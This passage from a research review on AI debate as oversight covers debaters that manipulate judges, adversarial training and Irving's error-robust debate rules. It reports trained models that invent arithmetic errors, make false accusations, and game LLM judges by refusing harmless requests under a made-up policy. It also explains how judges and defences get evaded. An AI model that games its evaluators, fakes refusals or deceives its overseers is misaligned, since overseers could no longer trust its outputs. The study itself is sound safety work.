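In another version, the proposer could reply to the critique. It too learned to write in bold and capitals and to make accusations against the critic. In one debate, the proposer had correctly solved a pair of equations, but the critic told the judge to look closely at a derivative. The proposer replied that the derivative was correct, which was true and easy to check. It also complained that the critic "misrepresents my argument" and called the criticism "baseless". The judge ruled for the proposer. Honest debaters can evidently learn to make accusations too, even when a plain answer would probably be enough.

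The proposer's replies helped despite their tone. With the weakened judge, verdicts stayed most reliable when the proposer could reply, less reliable with a critique alone, and least reliable with no critic. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order, and with replies it nearly matched its accuracy under the normal judge with a single critique. The replies seem to have discredited false accusations more than true ones, perhaps because they turned the judge's attention back to the mathematics. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, adding replies didn't help further.

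Kenton and colleagues also told some debaters to deceive. A proposer instructed to give convincing wrong answers did so at first, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training soon taught it to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions won more often. A critic instructed to mislead the weakened judge invented arithmetic errors, and training did not correct this critic, which had to argue against every solution. The judge's verdicts got worse, although the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as with an ordinary critic.

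Training a critic to persuade the judge of the truth was also hard. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and rewarded the critic using the true answers. The critic learned fairly well when it only had to classify solutions as right or wrong, but it improved slowly when it had to persuade the judge to reach the right verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too resistant to changing its verdict. An honest debater may therefore identify a false accusation and still struggle to convince the judge.

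### Choosing the best of many critiques

Arcadia Alignment tested a substitute for training that takes less compute. For each question, its researchers had the debater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, generate 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. They could then pick the solutions that did best with the judge and the critiques that did the most damage, without changing the model. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered only yes or no. The 28 questions covered programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles.

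Without a critic, choosing the solutions that the judge liked best raised accuracy by about 20 points on the puzzles. It lowered accuracy on the programming problems, even though the chosen solutions won more often. Adding a critic reduced this effect on the programming problems and the proofs. Adding replies as well helped further on the programming problems and the puzzles but hurt on the proofs.

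However, an ordinary critic did about as well as one optimised by choosing the most damaging critiques. This seems to conflict with the preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, in which debate with a frozen critic did no better than training without any critic. One possible explanation is that a proposer in training eventually learns to beat a critic that never changes, and that picking the best of ten or twenty answers is too weak to reveal this. Arcadia Alignment also say that their method could miss a small benefit, and that they may not have optimised the proposer enough for a better critic to matter.

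One example shows how selecting for persuasiveness can affect an argument. A program had to calculate the average number of steps a random walker needs to visit every point on a tree with several arms, starting from the centre. The proposer's formula was wrong. For a tree with two arms of one point each, it gives 6, but the correct answer is 5. A weak critique also arrived at 6, accepted the formula as happening to match in this case, and left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. A strong critique arrived at 4, rejected the formula as broken, and reduced the proposer's chance to zero.

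Arcadia Alignment counts the strong critique as a successful counterexample, and this tree does break the formula. But the correct number is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach the first point and an average of four more to reach the other. Both critiques made an arithmetic mistake, and the judge rewarded the one whose mistake contradicted the proposer. The critic's conclusion was correct here, but a false calculation in the same confident tone might work just as well against a correct formula.

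False accusations sometimes backfired. To save money, Arcadia Alignment didn't let the critics reason privately, so they often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then the judge was suspicious. A trained critic that could reason privately would discard its weak accusations before the judge saw them.

The method chooses the best arguments separately for each question, so the debater never learns a trick that works across many questions. Reinforcement learning can teach such tricks, and avoiding a warning sign that the judge was trained to watch for would be one of them.

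### Would a stronger judge solve the problem?

Two further studies trained models against AI judges with no opponent to expose any tricks, so the results are probably worse than they would be in a debate. But this setup allows a cleaner test of whether better judges resist manipulation.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate the scores of a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b. They then trained other models to score well with the small judges, and used gpt-oss-120b to score the results. When the small judges gave scores without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually received top scores from them, but all of the trained models ended up exploiting their judges, and their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Using larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed this.

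Models trained against judges that reasoned before scoring also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, which made those judges seem much better at first. When the researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of these models, they found that it had learned to fool both its training judge and gpt-oss-120b. It refused harmless requests, cited a policy it had made up, and added a note praising the refusal. This also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. The model, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 89.6% on a creative writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, ahead of several far more capable systems.

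This study comes closest to testing taught warning signs. The scoring instructions already contained rules that the researchers had written after seeing earlier manipulation attempts, but the model still got past them. The researchers then added rules aimed at the new trick, and gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. However, they did not train a comparison model against a judge without the rules, or measure whether the model had stopped using the tactics the rules described. The successful outputs still contained crude attempts to influence the judge, so the model may have succeeded despite the rules rather than by learning to avoid what they prohibited.

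Giving the judge criteria for a good answer did not help much either. The researchers had gpt-oss-120b write specific criteria for each request and gave them to a judge that did not reason. On a fixed test, the judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b rose from 87.8 to 89.7, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The models trained against this judge still learned to exploit it.

In another version of the experiment, the judge compared two answers. The trained model added requirements the user had never set, then met them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own, which put the rival answer at a disadvantage even though the trained model never mentioned it.

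In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) found wrong answers that could fool judges without such obvious tricks. Zhou had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without an answer key, then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou kept its accuracy low by stopping it from reasoning at length before it answered. Training raised the share of its own answers that the model accepted from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Other judges not used in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers.

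| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all agree | 44% | 55% |

After training, the wrong answers that passed were shorter on average and cleanly laid out, with their mistakes in the arithmetic. A judge trained to distrust padding would have found less of it than before, although the model had never faced such a judge. When the reward came from the panel of three judges instead, the share of wrong answers the panel accepted still rose from 41% to 73%.

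Making the judge write down its own answer before using the one it was given did help. On a sample of 128 problems, the judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was just told to recompute the answer. But this judge could solve 93% of the problems itself. On programming tasks, a small judge that got most of the problems wrong did slightly worse when it had to commit to an answer first. The method therefore works best on questions the judge can already answer, where debate is least needed.

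Training does not always expose a judge's weaknesses. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both the model and the judge, the model learned to fool the judge in three of five runs. A single run in which the model does not learn to fool the judge is therefore poor evidence that the judge is safe. Zhou also treats debate as a separate case, because an opponent may point out the error.

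### From alleged mistakes to alleged manipulation

The critics in these debates mostly claimed that a solution contained a mathematical error. A judge who can reason may be able to check that claim by doing the calculation, as the normal Gemini judge did with the logarithms. A judge can't check in the same way whether a lawyerly speech is evasive, so even a capable judge may believe a false charge of evasiveness, just as the weakened judge believed the critic's made-up claims.

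Some of the accusations concerned the opponent's conduct. The Gemini critic claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and the proposer claimed that the critic had misrepresented it. Nobody had told either to attack the other's honesty. A judge trained to look for manipulation would presumably reward such attacks more, but these experiments did not vary what the judge had learned, so they cannot show how much more.

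They also do little to test whether debaters avoid the signs a judge has been taught. The Gemini judge was instructed to ignore persuasive language, assess the critic carefully and watch for citations of results that do not exist. These are broad cautions, and Kenton and colleagues did not compare judges with and without them. To show avoidance, researchers would need to find that a sign became rarer because the judge had learned it.

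One result suggests that such a habit would spread easily. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the proposer's ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than its ability to solve them did. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific. A judge who has learned a fixed list of signs would use the same list in every debate, so a debater that learned what the list leaves out on a few hundred questions could use that knowledge on all the others.

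## Whether judge training repeats the failure of training against fixed attacks

Researchers in image recognition have spent more than a decade trying to train classifiers that doctored pictures cannot fool. In several early attempts, the classifier learned to resist the attack used in training but remained almost defenceless against stronger ones. A judge who learns a fixed list of warning signs may have the same weakness. Nobody has tested this with debate judges, so the image classifier results are useful evidence only to the extent that a debate resembles a doctored picture.

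### Pictures built to fool a classifier

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) altered a photograph by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. People could not see the change, but a leading network of the time gave the picture a different label.

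Their explanation is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a simple classifier computes a score by multiplying each of *n* pixel values by a weight and adding the results. An attacker who moves every pixel by *ε* in the direction that raises the score raises it by *εmn*, where *m* is the average size of a weight. With 150,000 pixel values, an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of 0.007 per pixel, the score rises by 10.5.

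In a neural network, the attacker can find the right direction for each pixel from the gradient, which tells how the network's loss (a measure of its error) responds to small changes in the picture. The fast gradient sign method calculates the gradient once and moves every pixel by *ε* in the direction that increases the loss:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ₓ*L*(*θ*, *x*, *y*)).

Here *x* is the picture, *y* its correct label and *θ* the network's parameters. This single step made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

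Adversarial training adds such pictures to the training data, with their correct labels, and keeps making new ones as the network changes. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this, the error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They also tried training networks on digits with random noise of the same size, but this gave almost no protection, and those networks still misread 86% to 90% of the attacked digits. This is a discouraging precedent for training judges on whatever dishonest speeches happen to be available.

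### The worst case and its stand-in

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what adversarial training should achieve:

min over *θ* of E[ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ].

*S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as moving each pixel by at most *ε*. The inner maximum is the largest loss that any permitted change *δ* can cause on a given picture. E averages these worst losses over all the pictures, and the outer minimum is the smallest average that any choice of parameters can achieve. If the average is close to zero, almost no permitted change can fool the network, including changes nobody has thought of.

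Finding the exact inner maximum for a large network is impractical, so developers use some attack *A* in its place:

min over *θ* of E[ *L*(*θ*, *x* + *A*(*x*, *θ*), *y*) ].

The attack never does more damage than the true maximum and may do much less. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) therefore gives two possible explanations for a low training loss. The network may have become hard to fool, so that even the worst permitted change does little harm. Or it may have changed so that *A* misses harmful changes that still exist. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate minimum and compare it to reward hacking, because the network meets the stated goal but not the intended one.

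In this literature, a "fixed attack" usually means a fixed method that produces new images as the network changes. The worked examples in a judging course are more strictly fixed, because nobody rewrites them as the judge improves.

### Training against a single step

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tried adversarial training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The attack they used in training took one step towards the label the network considered least likely. They then tested the network against an iterated version, which takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one. Both attacks could change each pixel's brightness by up to 16 levels out of 255. The table shows the share of pictures the network classified correctly.

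| Pictures | Ordinary network | Network trained on single-step attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| Single-step attack | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterated attack | 0.7% | 1.5% |

Testing only the single-step attack would have made the problem look nearly solved. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterated attacks, but this took a lot of computation and brought no benefit.

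When they trained the network on a version of the attack that uses the correct label, it classified attacked pictures more accurately than unaltered ones. They think the attack's single step changes a picture so predictably that the network learns to recognise the change and read the correct label from it. They call this label leaking. Learning to recognise these changes did not help the network against pictures altered in other ways.

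Tramèr and colleagues examined the same trained network and found that it was much less resistant to single-step attacks than it had appeared. It misclassified 26.6% of pictures under the original attack, but 64.8% when they altered each picture slightly at random before taking the step. An ordinary network's error under the improved attack was 80.0%, so the training had reduced errors by about 15 percentage points, not the 43 measured under the original attack.

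The training had partly disabled the attack. Tramèr and colleagues attacked both the trained network and its ordinary version, then tested the resulting pictures on a different, undefended network. That network misclassified 31.1% of the pictures made by attacking the trained network and 39.2% of those made by attacking the ordinary version. Near each original picture, the trained network's gradients had become worse than random directions for finding harmful changes.

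As a remedy, they trained networks partly on pictures made by attacking other, unchanging networks, because a network in training can't weaken attacks it has no influence over. This reduced the error from 40.8% to about 34% on the most harmful pictures transferred from other networks. But an attacker with full access to the new network could still fool it with iterated attacks about as often as before.

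A high average accuracy can hide poor accuracy against particular attacks. In a 2017 competition, one network trained in this way won the first round, and most of the leading entries in the final round built on it. The eventual winner averaged 95.3% accuracy over all the submitted attacks, but its accuracy on some of them was as low as 11.8%.

*Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020), however, describes extra terms in the training loss that discourage a network from distorting its gradients, and reports that networks given single-step training with these terms resist iterated attacks too.

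### Stronger attacks, and defences that only seemed strong

Mądry and colleagues did better by approximating the inner maximum more closely. Their attack, projected gradient descent, starts from a random permitted change and takes repeated small steps that increase the loss, returning to the permitted set whenever a step leaves it. They ran it from 100,000 starting points on individual pictures, and the final losses were all similar. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to find a much higher loss.

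Networks trained against this attack kept a good part of their accuracy. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 98.8% to 89.3% under the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it fell from 87.3% to 45.8%, which they called "still far from satisfactory". They also confirmed that training on large single-step attacks gave no resistance to iterated ones. Very small networks trained against the strong attack sometimes learned nothing and gave every picture the same label.

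Many other defences of the time turned out to be weak. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted, all supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on making the gradient useless. Some altered each picture at random before classifying it, and others included a processing step through which no gradient could pass. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random alterations, or replaced the processing step with a smooth approximation. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly, and four of the seven fell to 0% accuracy. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

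Researchers responded by testing their defences against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested. Almost none did so in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences that illustrated different ideas and circumvented all of them. Most of the researchers who proposed these defences had tried adaptive attacks, but they had often reused attacks that beat an earlier defence without adapting them to their own. Several of the defences had been combined with adversarial training, and many of these combinations did worse than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training had not reliably found harmful changes for the networks to learn to resist.

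Adaptive attacks can be automated to some extent, although Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that they could not be, since each needed careful fitting. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented a tool that assembles attacks from reusable parts to suit each defence. For ten of the 24 defended models tested, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than the best existing automatic tool, and for the rest its attacks were about as strong or stronger. This matters for debate because reinforcement learning automatically fits the debater's tactics to the judge.

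Adversarial training mostly failed when it used a weak stand-in for the worst case, but a strong stand-in gave partial resistance to the kind of attack used in training, so the results do not show that the method fails in general. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as holding up in tests, although it scales poorly to large models, reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered images and doesn't carry over to other kinds of attack. For language models, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second*, got past 12 recent defences with attacks adapted to them. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

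### The judge as classifier

The parts of adversarial training correspond to parts of a debate fairly well.

| Image classification | Debate with a trained judge |
| --- | --- |
| The classifier | The judge |
| The correct label | The correct answer to the question |
| The permitted changes to a picture | Everything the rules let a debater say |
| The fixed attack used in training | The warning signs and worked examples in the course |
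| The inner maximum | The training of the dishonest debater against the judge |

Let *φ* stand for what the judge has learned, so that the honest debater's chance of winning becomes *W*(*φ*, *h*, *d*). A course tries to find a *φ* that makes *W* large on average over the dishonest speeches in its examples. The debaters then train, and the dishonest side looks for the *d* that makes *W* smallest for that *φ*. In adversarial training the two searches alternate, so the classifier can learn from each new attack, but a frozen judge's *φ* stays the same while the debaters train.

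If this comparison holds, a course should help a judge most against the tactics it teaches and least against debaters who trained with that judge. It may also help against debaters who trained with a different judge. Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern in networks they trained on adversarial pictures made using other networks. The training improved resistance to attacks made using other networks, but not to iterated attacks made with full access to the trained network.

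Judge training probably also has a counterpart to label leaking. If one instructor or AI model writes all the manipulative examples, judges may learn to recognise that writer's habits and score very well on a final test from the same source. The main tests of inoculation games run a similar risk. Kurakin and colleagues also found that networks trained on changes of a single size resisted only changes of that size, and they recommended varying it. Likewise, a course that teaches only blatant padding may leave judges unprepared for a speech that is slightly too long.

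A judge could also seem robust because the debaters cannot learn from its verdicts, much as a randomised classifier gives an attacker no clear gradient to follow. If a judge decides many debates almost at random, a dishonest debater gets little information about which tactics work, so a short training run may find no way to fool the judge. Longer training, or averaging several verdicts on each debate, could still find one. Kenton and colleagues suggested that the judge's inconsistency might be one reason a critic rewarded for correct verdicts learned so slowly.

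Athalye and colleagues list symptoms of an attack that is failing for this kind of reason, and some would apply to debaters. One is that a weaker attack beats a stronger one. If tricks that people write by hand fool the judge more often than those a debater learned in training, the training is a poor search for weaknesses, and its failure to find them is little evidence that the judge has none.

### An opponent who can point at the trick

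The most important difference in the judge's favour is that the other debater wins by pointing out the deception, whereas nobody tells an image classifier which pixels have been changed. A dishonest debater therefore needs an argument that still works after the best available reply.

The digit game in the original debate proposal is a small test of this, because the judge was an image classifier and the players had full access to it when searching for moves. An attack this strong would have defeated most of the defended image classifiers, but an honest player used the same search and won nearly nine games in ten. The rules also helped the honest player, since the liar could only reveal real pixels, not change them.

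Critics also helped in the mathematics experiments, where the proposer stopped forging reviews once a critic was added. But the critics also learned to attack correct solutions. Image classifiers don't face this danger, because an altered image can't make false claims about an unaltered one. An opponent therefore clearly helps only when the judge can check its accusations.

### What a false claim rules out

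Debate has a source of resistance to attack that image classifiers lack, because a dishonest debater has to defend a particular wrong answer and, as with clause 31, may have to make claims that fail when checked. Someone attacking an image classifier can change every pixel freely within the permitted range.

The advantage depends on the judge looking at the evidence, and even then omissions and obfuscated arguments can weaken it. A debater can adjust the tone, length and vocabulary of its arguments whichever answer it defends, much as an attacker can adjust the pixels of an image, so a course that teaches judges about style makes little use of the advantage.

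### No agreed limit on the attack

Researchers who work on image classifiers can define exactly which attacks they are defending against. A typical rule lets an attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little to change what the picture shows. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that work on language models almost always leaves the attack unbounded, because any input might produce the unwanted result. They add that even the bounded problem remains largely unsolved for images after a decade of work.

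There is no agreed way to measure the size of a change to an argument. Deleting the word "not" is a tiny edit that reverses the meaning, while rewriting a whole speech in plainer words may leave the meaning alone. Without a set *S*, the inner maximum is undefined, and nobody can claim that a course covers the tactics a debater might use. Even with a well-defined set, training protects only against the attacks in it. Athalye and colleagues note that networks trained on one measure of distance gain only limited resistance to changes measured in another way. A debate judge trained on jargon probably faces a bigger jump when it meets an omission.

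Debate rules can set some limits. Kenton and colleagues capped the length of critiques, and the game became stable. But a length cap doesn't restrict the meaning of what a debater says, so it removes one family of tactics and gives no general guarantee.

Unlike an image attacker, a debater cannot erase the evidence. Mądry and colleagues observe that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture plain grey, after which no classifier could succeed. Whatever a debater says, the lease will still contain clause 31. The judge can therefore always recover the correct answer in principle, although in practice an argument too long to check may hide the evidence almost as completely.

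### Concepts and patterns

Goodfellow and colleagues took adversarial examples as a sign that classifiers were not learning "the true underlying concepts" behind the labels. People can learn concepts, so a judge who understands that padding misleads by hiding how little a speech proves might recognise a kind of padding that the course did not cover. A network that had learned the traces of the single-step attack could not recognise a new kind of attack in this way.

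The difference is probably real but smaller than it sounds. In the detective-story debates, participants who already knew a tactic followed it as often as those who didn't. In the lie detection experiments, a placebo course that taught irrelevant signs did almost as well as the real one. If trained judges were applying a concept, valid signs should have helped them much more than irrelevant ones. Concepts can also be out of date. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI agents doing safety research are likely to make errors unlike human ones, so a course built from the history of human rhetoric may miss tactics that only an AI debater would find.

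Networks can also learn more than shallow patterns. When Goodfellow and colleagues adversarially trained a network to recognise digits, its weights became more localised and easier to interpret. AI judges, unlike image classifiers, can take instructions in words. The judge in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges* was given written rules about earlier manipulation attempts, but the model trained against it still got past them. Even if a judge understands a rule well enough to follow it, an opponent can find what the rule leaves out.

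### Slow judges and their stand-ins

Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps of gradient descent on their pictures. A human judge can't be questioned that often and provides no gradients. In the mathematics experiment with Qwen debaters, the judge's verdicts began to deteriorate sharply after about 25,000 debates. At ten minutes per verdict, a human judge would need more than 4,000 hours, or about two working years, to judge that many.

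This would protect human judges if debaters trained only on those judges' verdicts. But most of the training would use a model that predicts the verdicts, and debaters can query it as often as they like. Using arguments that fool the model to fool the judges would be like a transfer attack on image classifiers, in which pictures made by attacking one network are used to fool another. The network that Kurakin and colleagues trained misclassified 22.0% of unaltered pictures and 36.3% of those made by attacking a different, undefended network, so the attack partly carried over without any access to the target.

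Iterated attacks transferred less well than single-step ones, so an argument tuned closely to the model of the judge may fail to persuade a real person. This reduces the risk somewhat if a person reads the final debate. It helps less during training, where the model's verdicts determine the reward and debaters can gain as much from the model's own mistakes as from the human mistakes it copied. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes of its own, but it would also reproduce the judge's weaknesses more closely, and debaters could find them.

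Developers could use such a model to look for the weaknesses themselves. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes using models of human cognitive bias in adversarial fine-tuning, and describing how people judge with signal detection theory. It draws on a suggestion by Buhl and colleagues to train one debater against a fixed opponent, so that the trained debater uncovers flaws a human judge might miss. This would help judges only if developers act on the flaws before a dishonest debater can use them.

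A debate judge has better prospects than the image classifiers of 2016, mainly because an opponent can point to evidence that the dishonest side cannot change. Little of that advantage comes from a list of stylistic warning signs. Training a judge on such a list seems to repeat the failure of training against fixed attacks, and it leaves the judge somewhat worse off than the classifiers because there is no limit on what debaters may say.

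### The questions debaters steer judges towards

A dishonest debater can also choose where to attack. Judges are normally tested on ordinary questions, but a debate narrows a large question down to a small one for the judge to settle, and the debaters influence which one. Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, states this problem precisely in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), a post for the alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute.

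Irving treats the human judge as a function *H* that takes a question and returns an answer, which may vary each time. Debate is a shortcut through a long computation that would consult this judge many times. Asking more questions averages out the judge's random errors but not the systematic ones, so the computation has to avoid the systematic ones by reaching its answer through other questions.

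How often the judge errs depends on where the questions come from. Irving distinguishes a natural distribution, such as the questions people ordinarily receive, from an induced distribution, the questions that trained debaters end up putting to the judge. The two can be very different, and most induced questions might fall within the small fraction of natural ones that people get wrong.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a judge is wrong about 1% of ordinary lease questions, all of them about how a late amendment affects an earlier clause. If trained debaters bring 60% of their disputes down to a question of that kind, the judge will be wrong in 60% of debates. More generally, if the judge errs on a fraction *ε* of natural questions, and debaters can make no question more than *K* times as common as it naturally is, then

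error rate in debates ≤ *Kε*.

Halving *ε* through a course also halves this limit, but debaters can restore it by doubling *K*. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, which Irving co-authored, describes a similar effect in AI-generated safety research, where optimisation pressure skews mistakes towards those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

Developers can observe the induced distribution by recording what trained debaters ask, but they may not know the natural distribution. Irving stresses that the claim that judges are mostly right on either distribution remains an assumption.

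### Letting one debater overwrite some answers

Irving proposes assuming only that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction *ε* of questions from a distribution *μ*, with no assumption about which ones. The debate then has to reach conclusions that would hold whichever questions the judge gets wrong, up to that fraction.

One debater, Alice, tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to show that she has failed. Bob chooses a rule that marks at most a fraction *ε* of the questions in *μ* for rejection. Whenever the judge answers a marked question, Bob may replace the answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited ability, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that is robust to an *ε* fraction of errors.

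Suppose *ε* is 1% and Alice argues that the tenant may not sublet. Her case rests on the judge's answer to whether clause 31 covers a lease signed in 2017. Questions about start dates make up 0.6% of ordinary questions, so Bob can mark them all, overwrite the answer and win, although Alice is right. Now suppose Alice can also rely on a letter in which the landlord refused permission, and questions about such letters make up 0.7% of ordinary questions. Bob can mark either kind but not both, because together they exceed 1%, so Alice wins using the kind he doesn't mark.

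The rule works against steering because Bob gives up little by marking a rare question. If a dishonest Alice brings the debate down to an unusual question that people get wrong, an honest Bob can overwrite the answer without persuading the judge that it is mistaken or showing that Alice used a trick. A dishonest Bob can abuse the rule to block true statements, so Alice's defeat should count as a failure to establish the statement, not as proof that it is false.

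Bob's marking rule would be far too large to write out, because it must cover every possible question. Irving suggests saving a snapshot of Bob at the start, called Cliff, and asking Cliff whether to reject each question as it arises. Resetting Cliff every time keeps the answers consistent, and trying Cliff on random questions from *μ* shows whether he rejects too many. Cliff would have to think through a great deal in advance, which could be very hard, and Irving does not know how to let him do it gradually. The guarantee is also less clear for debaters with limited ability, who can only use marking rules with a short enough description.

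### Wei Dai's objection

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asks how anyone could choose *ε*. Irving wants assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but many important questions have no correct answer on record to compare with the judge's.

Wei Dai then doubts whether many true statements would survive the rule. Wei Dai's analogy replaces the human judge with an oracle that knows whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Alice and Bob debate whether one program, *T*, stops. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on *T*, so Bob can overwrite all of those. Alice then loses unless she can prove her case without the oracle, even though the oracle is never wrong. Wei Dai is unsure how relevant the analogy is, and asks whether Bob chooses what to mark after seeing the question. Irving's version with Cliff starts from the question and takes the snapshot afterwards,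 which suggests that Bob does.

Irving's reply offers two ways to set *ε*. Where more experts or more time would produce better answers, developers could compare those answers with the judge's to estimate how often the judge is wrong, but they would need to know *μ*, which is hard. Otherwise, they could raise *ε* until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. Irving admits that this second method "isn't amazing", since it would base *ε* on how high it can go before progress stops rather than on what is safe.

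The reply addresses the choice of *ε* but not the oracle example. The example threatens the method's usefulness more than its safety, because Alice would probably fail to establish something true. That failure could still be serious, since debate is meant for difficult and specialised questions, and the human judgements that bear on a new scientific claim may all be rare enough for Bob to overwrite.

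Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thinks the method needs a much richer account of human error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated, and manipulation produces errors in a particular direction. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda calls for research on sources of systematic error, including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. If the same judge answers a question about clause 31 correctly after a calm explanation and wrongly after a false accusation, it is unclear whether that question belongs to the *ε* fraction. Counting each presentation as a separate question would remove the ambiguity from the definition, but developers would then need to know how judges respond to the presentations that a trained debater will choose, and they cannot learn this by testing judges on ordinary ones.

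## Defences that do not rest on a fixed list of signs

A fixed list of warning signs is easy to beat because a debater can change its tone and wording with almost no effort. Other defences make the judge rely on things that are harder to fake, or change the rules so that false accusations are rewarded less. Word limits and a right of reply have helped in training runs on mathematics. Most of the other ideas have not been tested against a debater trained to beat them.

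### Checking claims instead of manner

Checking the debaters' claims can in principle protect against both hiding warning signs and falsely accusing an opponent of showing them, but only if judges actually do the checking. For example, a judge who works out whether clause 31 covers a tenant's lease can ignore how either debater talks. A dishonest debater then gains nothing by dropping its jargon, and little by calling its opponent evasive, because that accusation has no bearing on the lease.

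In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested AI judges. A proposer wrote a solution, a critic chose whether to agree with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. The judge could see the full problem and solution. None of the models were trained for these roles.

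The researchers tested five pairs of models and scored the judges in a way that penalises approving everything. Compared with consultancy, the critic raised the judges' score by 14 to 16 points out of 100 in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. One of the three gains shrank to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

A critic helped when it was better than the judge alone at telling correct solutions from wrong ones and the judge tested its claims instead of treating them as testimony. Both conditions held in the three pairs that improved and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Elasky and colleagues also warn that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

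In one programming problem, a critic helped the judge find a bug. The program had to build a tree whose subtree sizes added up to a given total. It rejected totals smaller than the number of points, *n*, but the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge wrote a test with three points and a total of 3, and found that the program built a tree with a total of 5 instead of rejecting the input.

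In another debate, the critic correctly objected that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge replied with a table in which the program handled zero as a special case. The program contained no such case, but the judge approved it with 99% confidence.

The table shows how often judges did their own checking when they reached a correct verdict.

| Judge | Did the critic help? | Checked under consultancy | Checked in debate |
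| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-35B, programs | Yes | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | Yes | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, puzzles | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B, programs | No | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B, programs | No | 67% | 53% |

An AI reviewer produced these figures from transcripts, and no person checked its work, so only the large differences are reliable. These differences suggest that a critic can make a weak judge check less, perhaps because the judge can rely on the critic's opinion.

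Even the judges that benefited may have relied on the critic. In a follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that one such judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it gets right, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They suspect that the judge was mostly rubber-stamping the critic. Some of the drop is probably because the questions that a good critic gets wrong tend to be hard. But a judge that rubber-stamps an honest critic would have little protection against a dishonest one.

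### How often untrained critics invent faults

The same experiment gives a baseline for false accusations. Elasky and colleagues call an objection "fabricated" if the solution it objects to is correct. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Critic | Fabricated objections, as a share of all decisions | As a share of all objections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, puzzles | 0.8% | 3% |
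| Claude Opus 4.6, puzzles | 1.7% | 8% |
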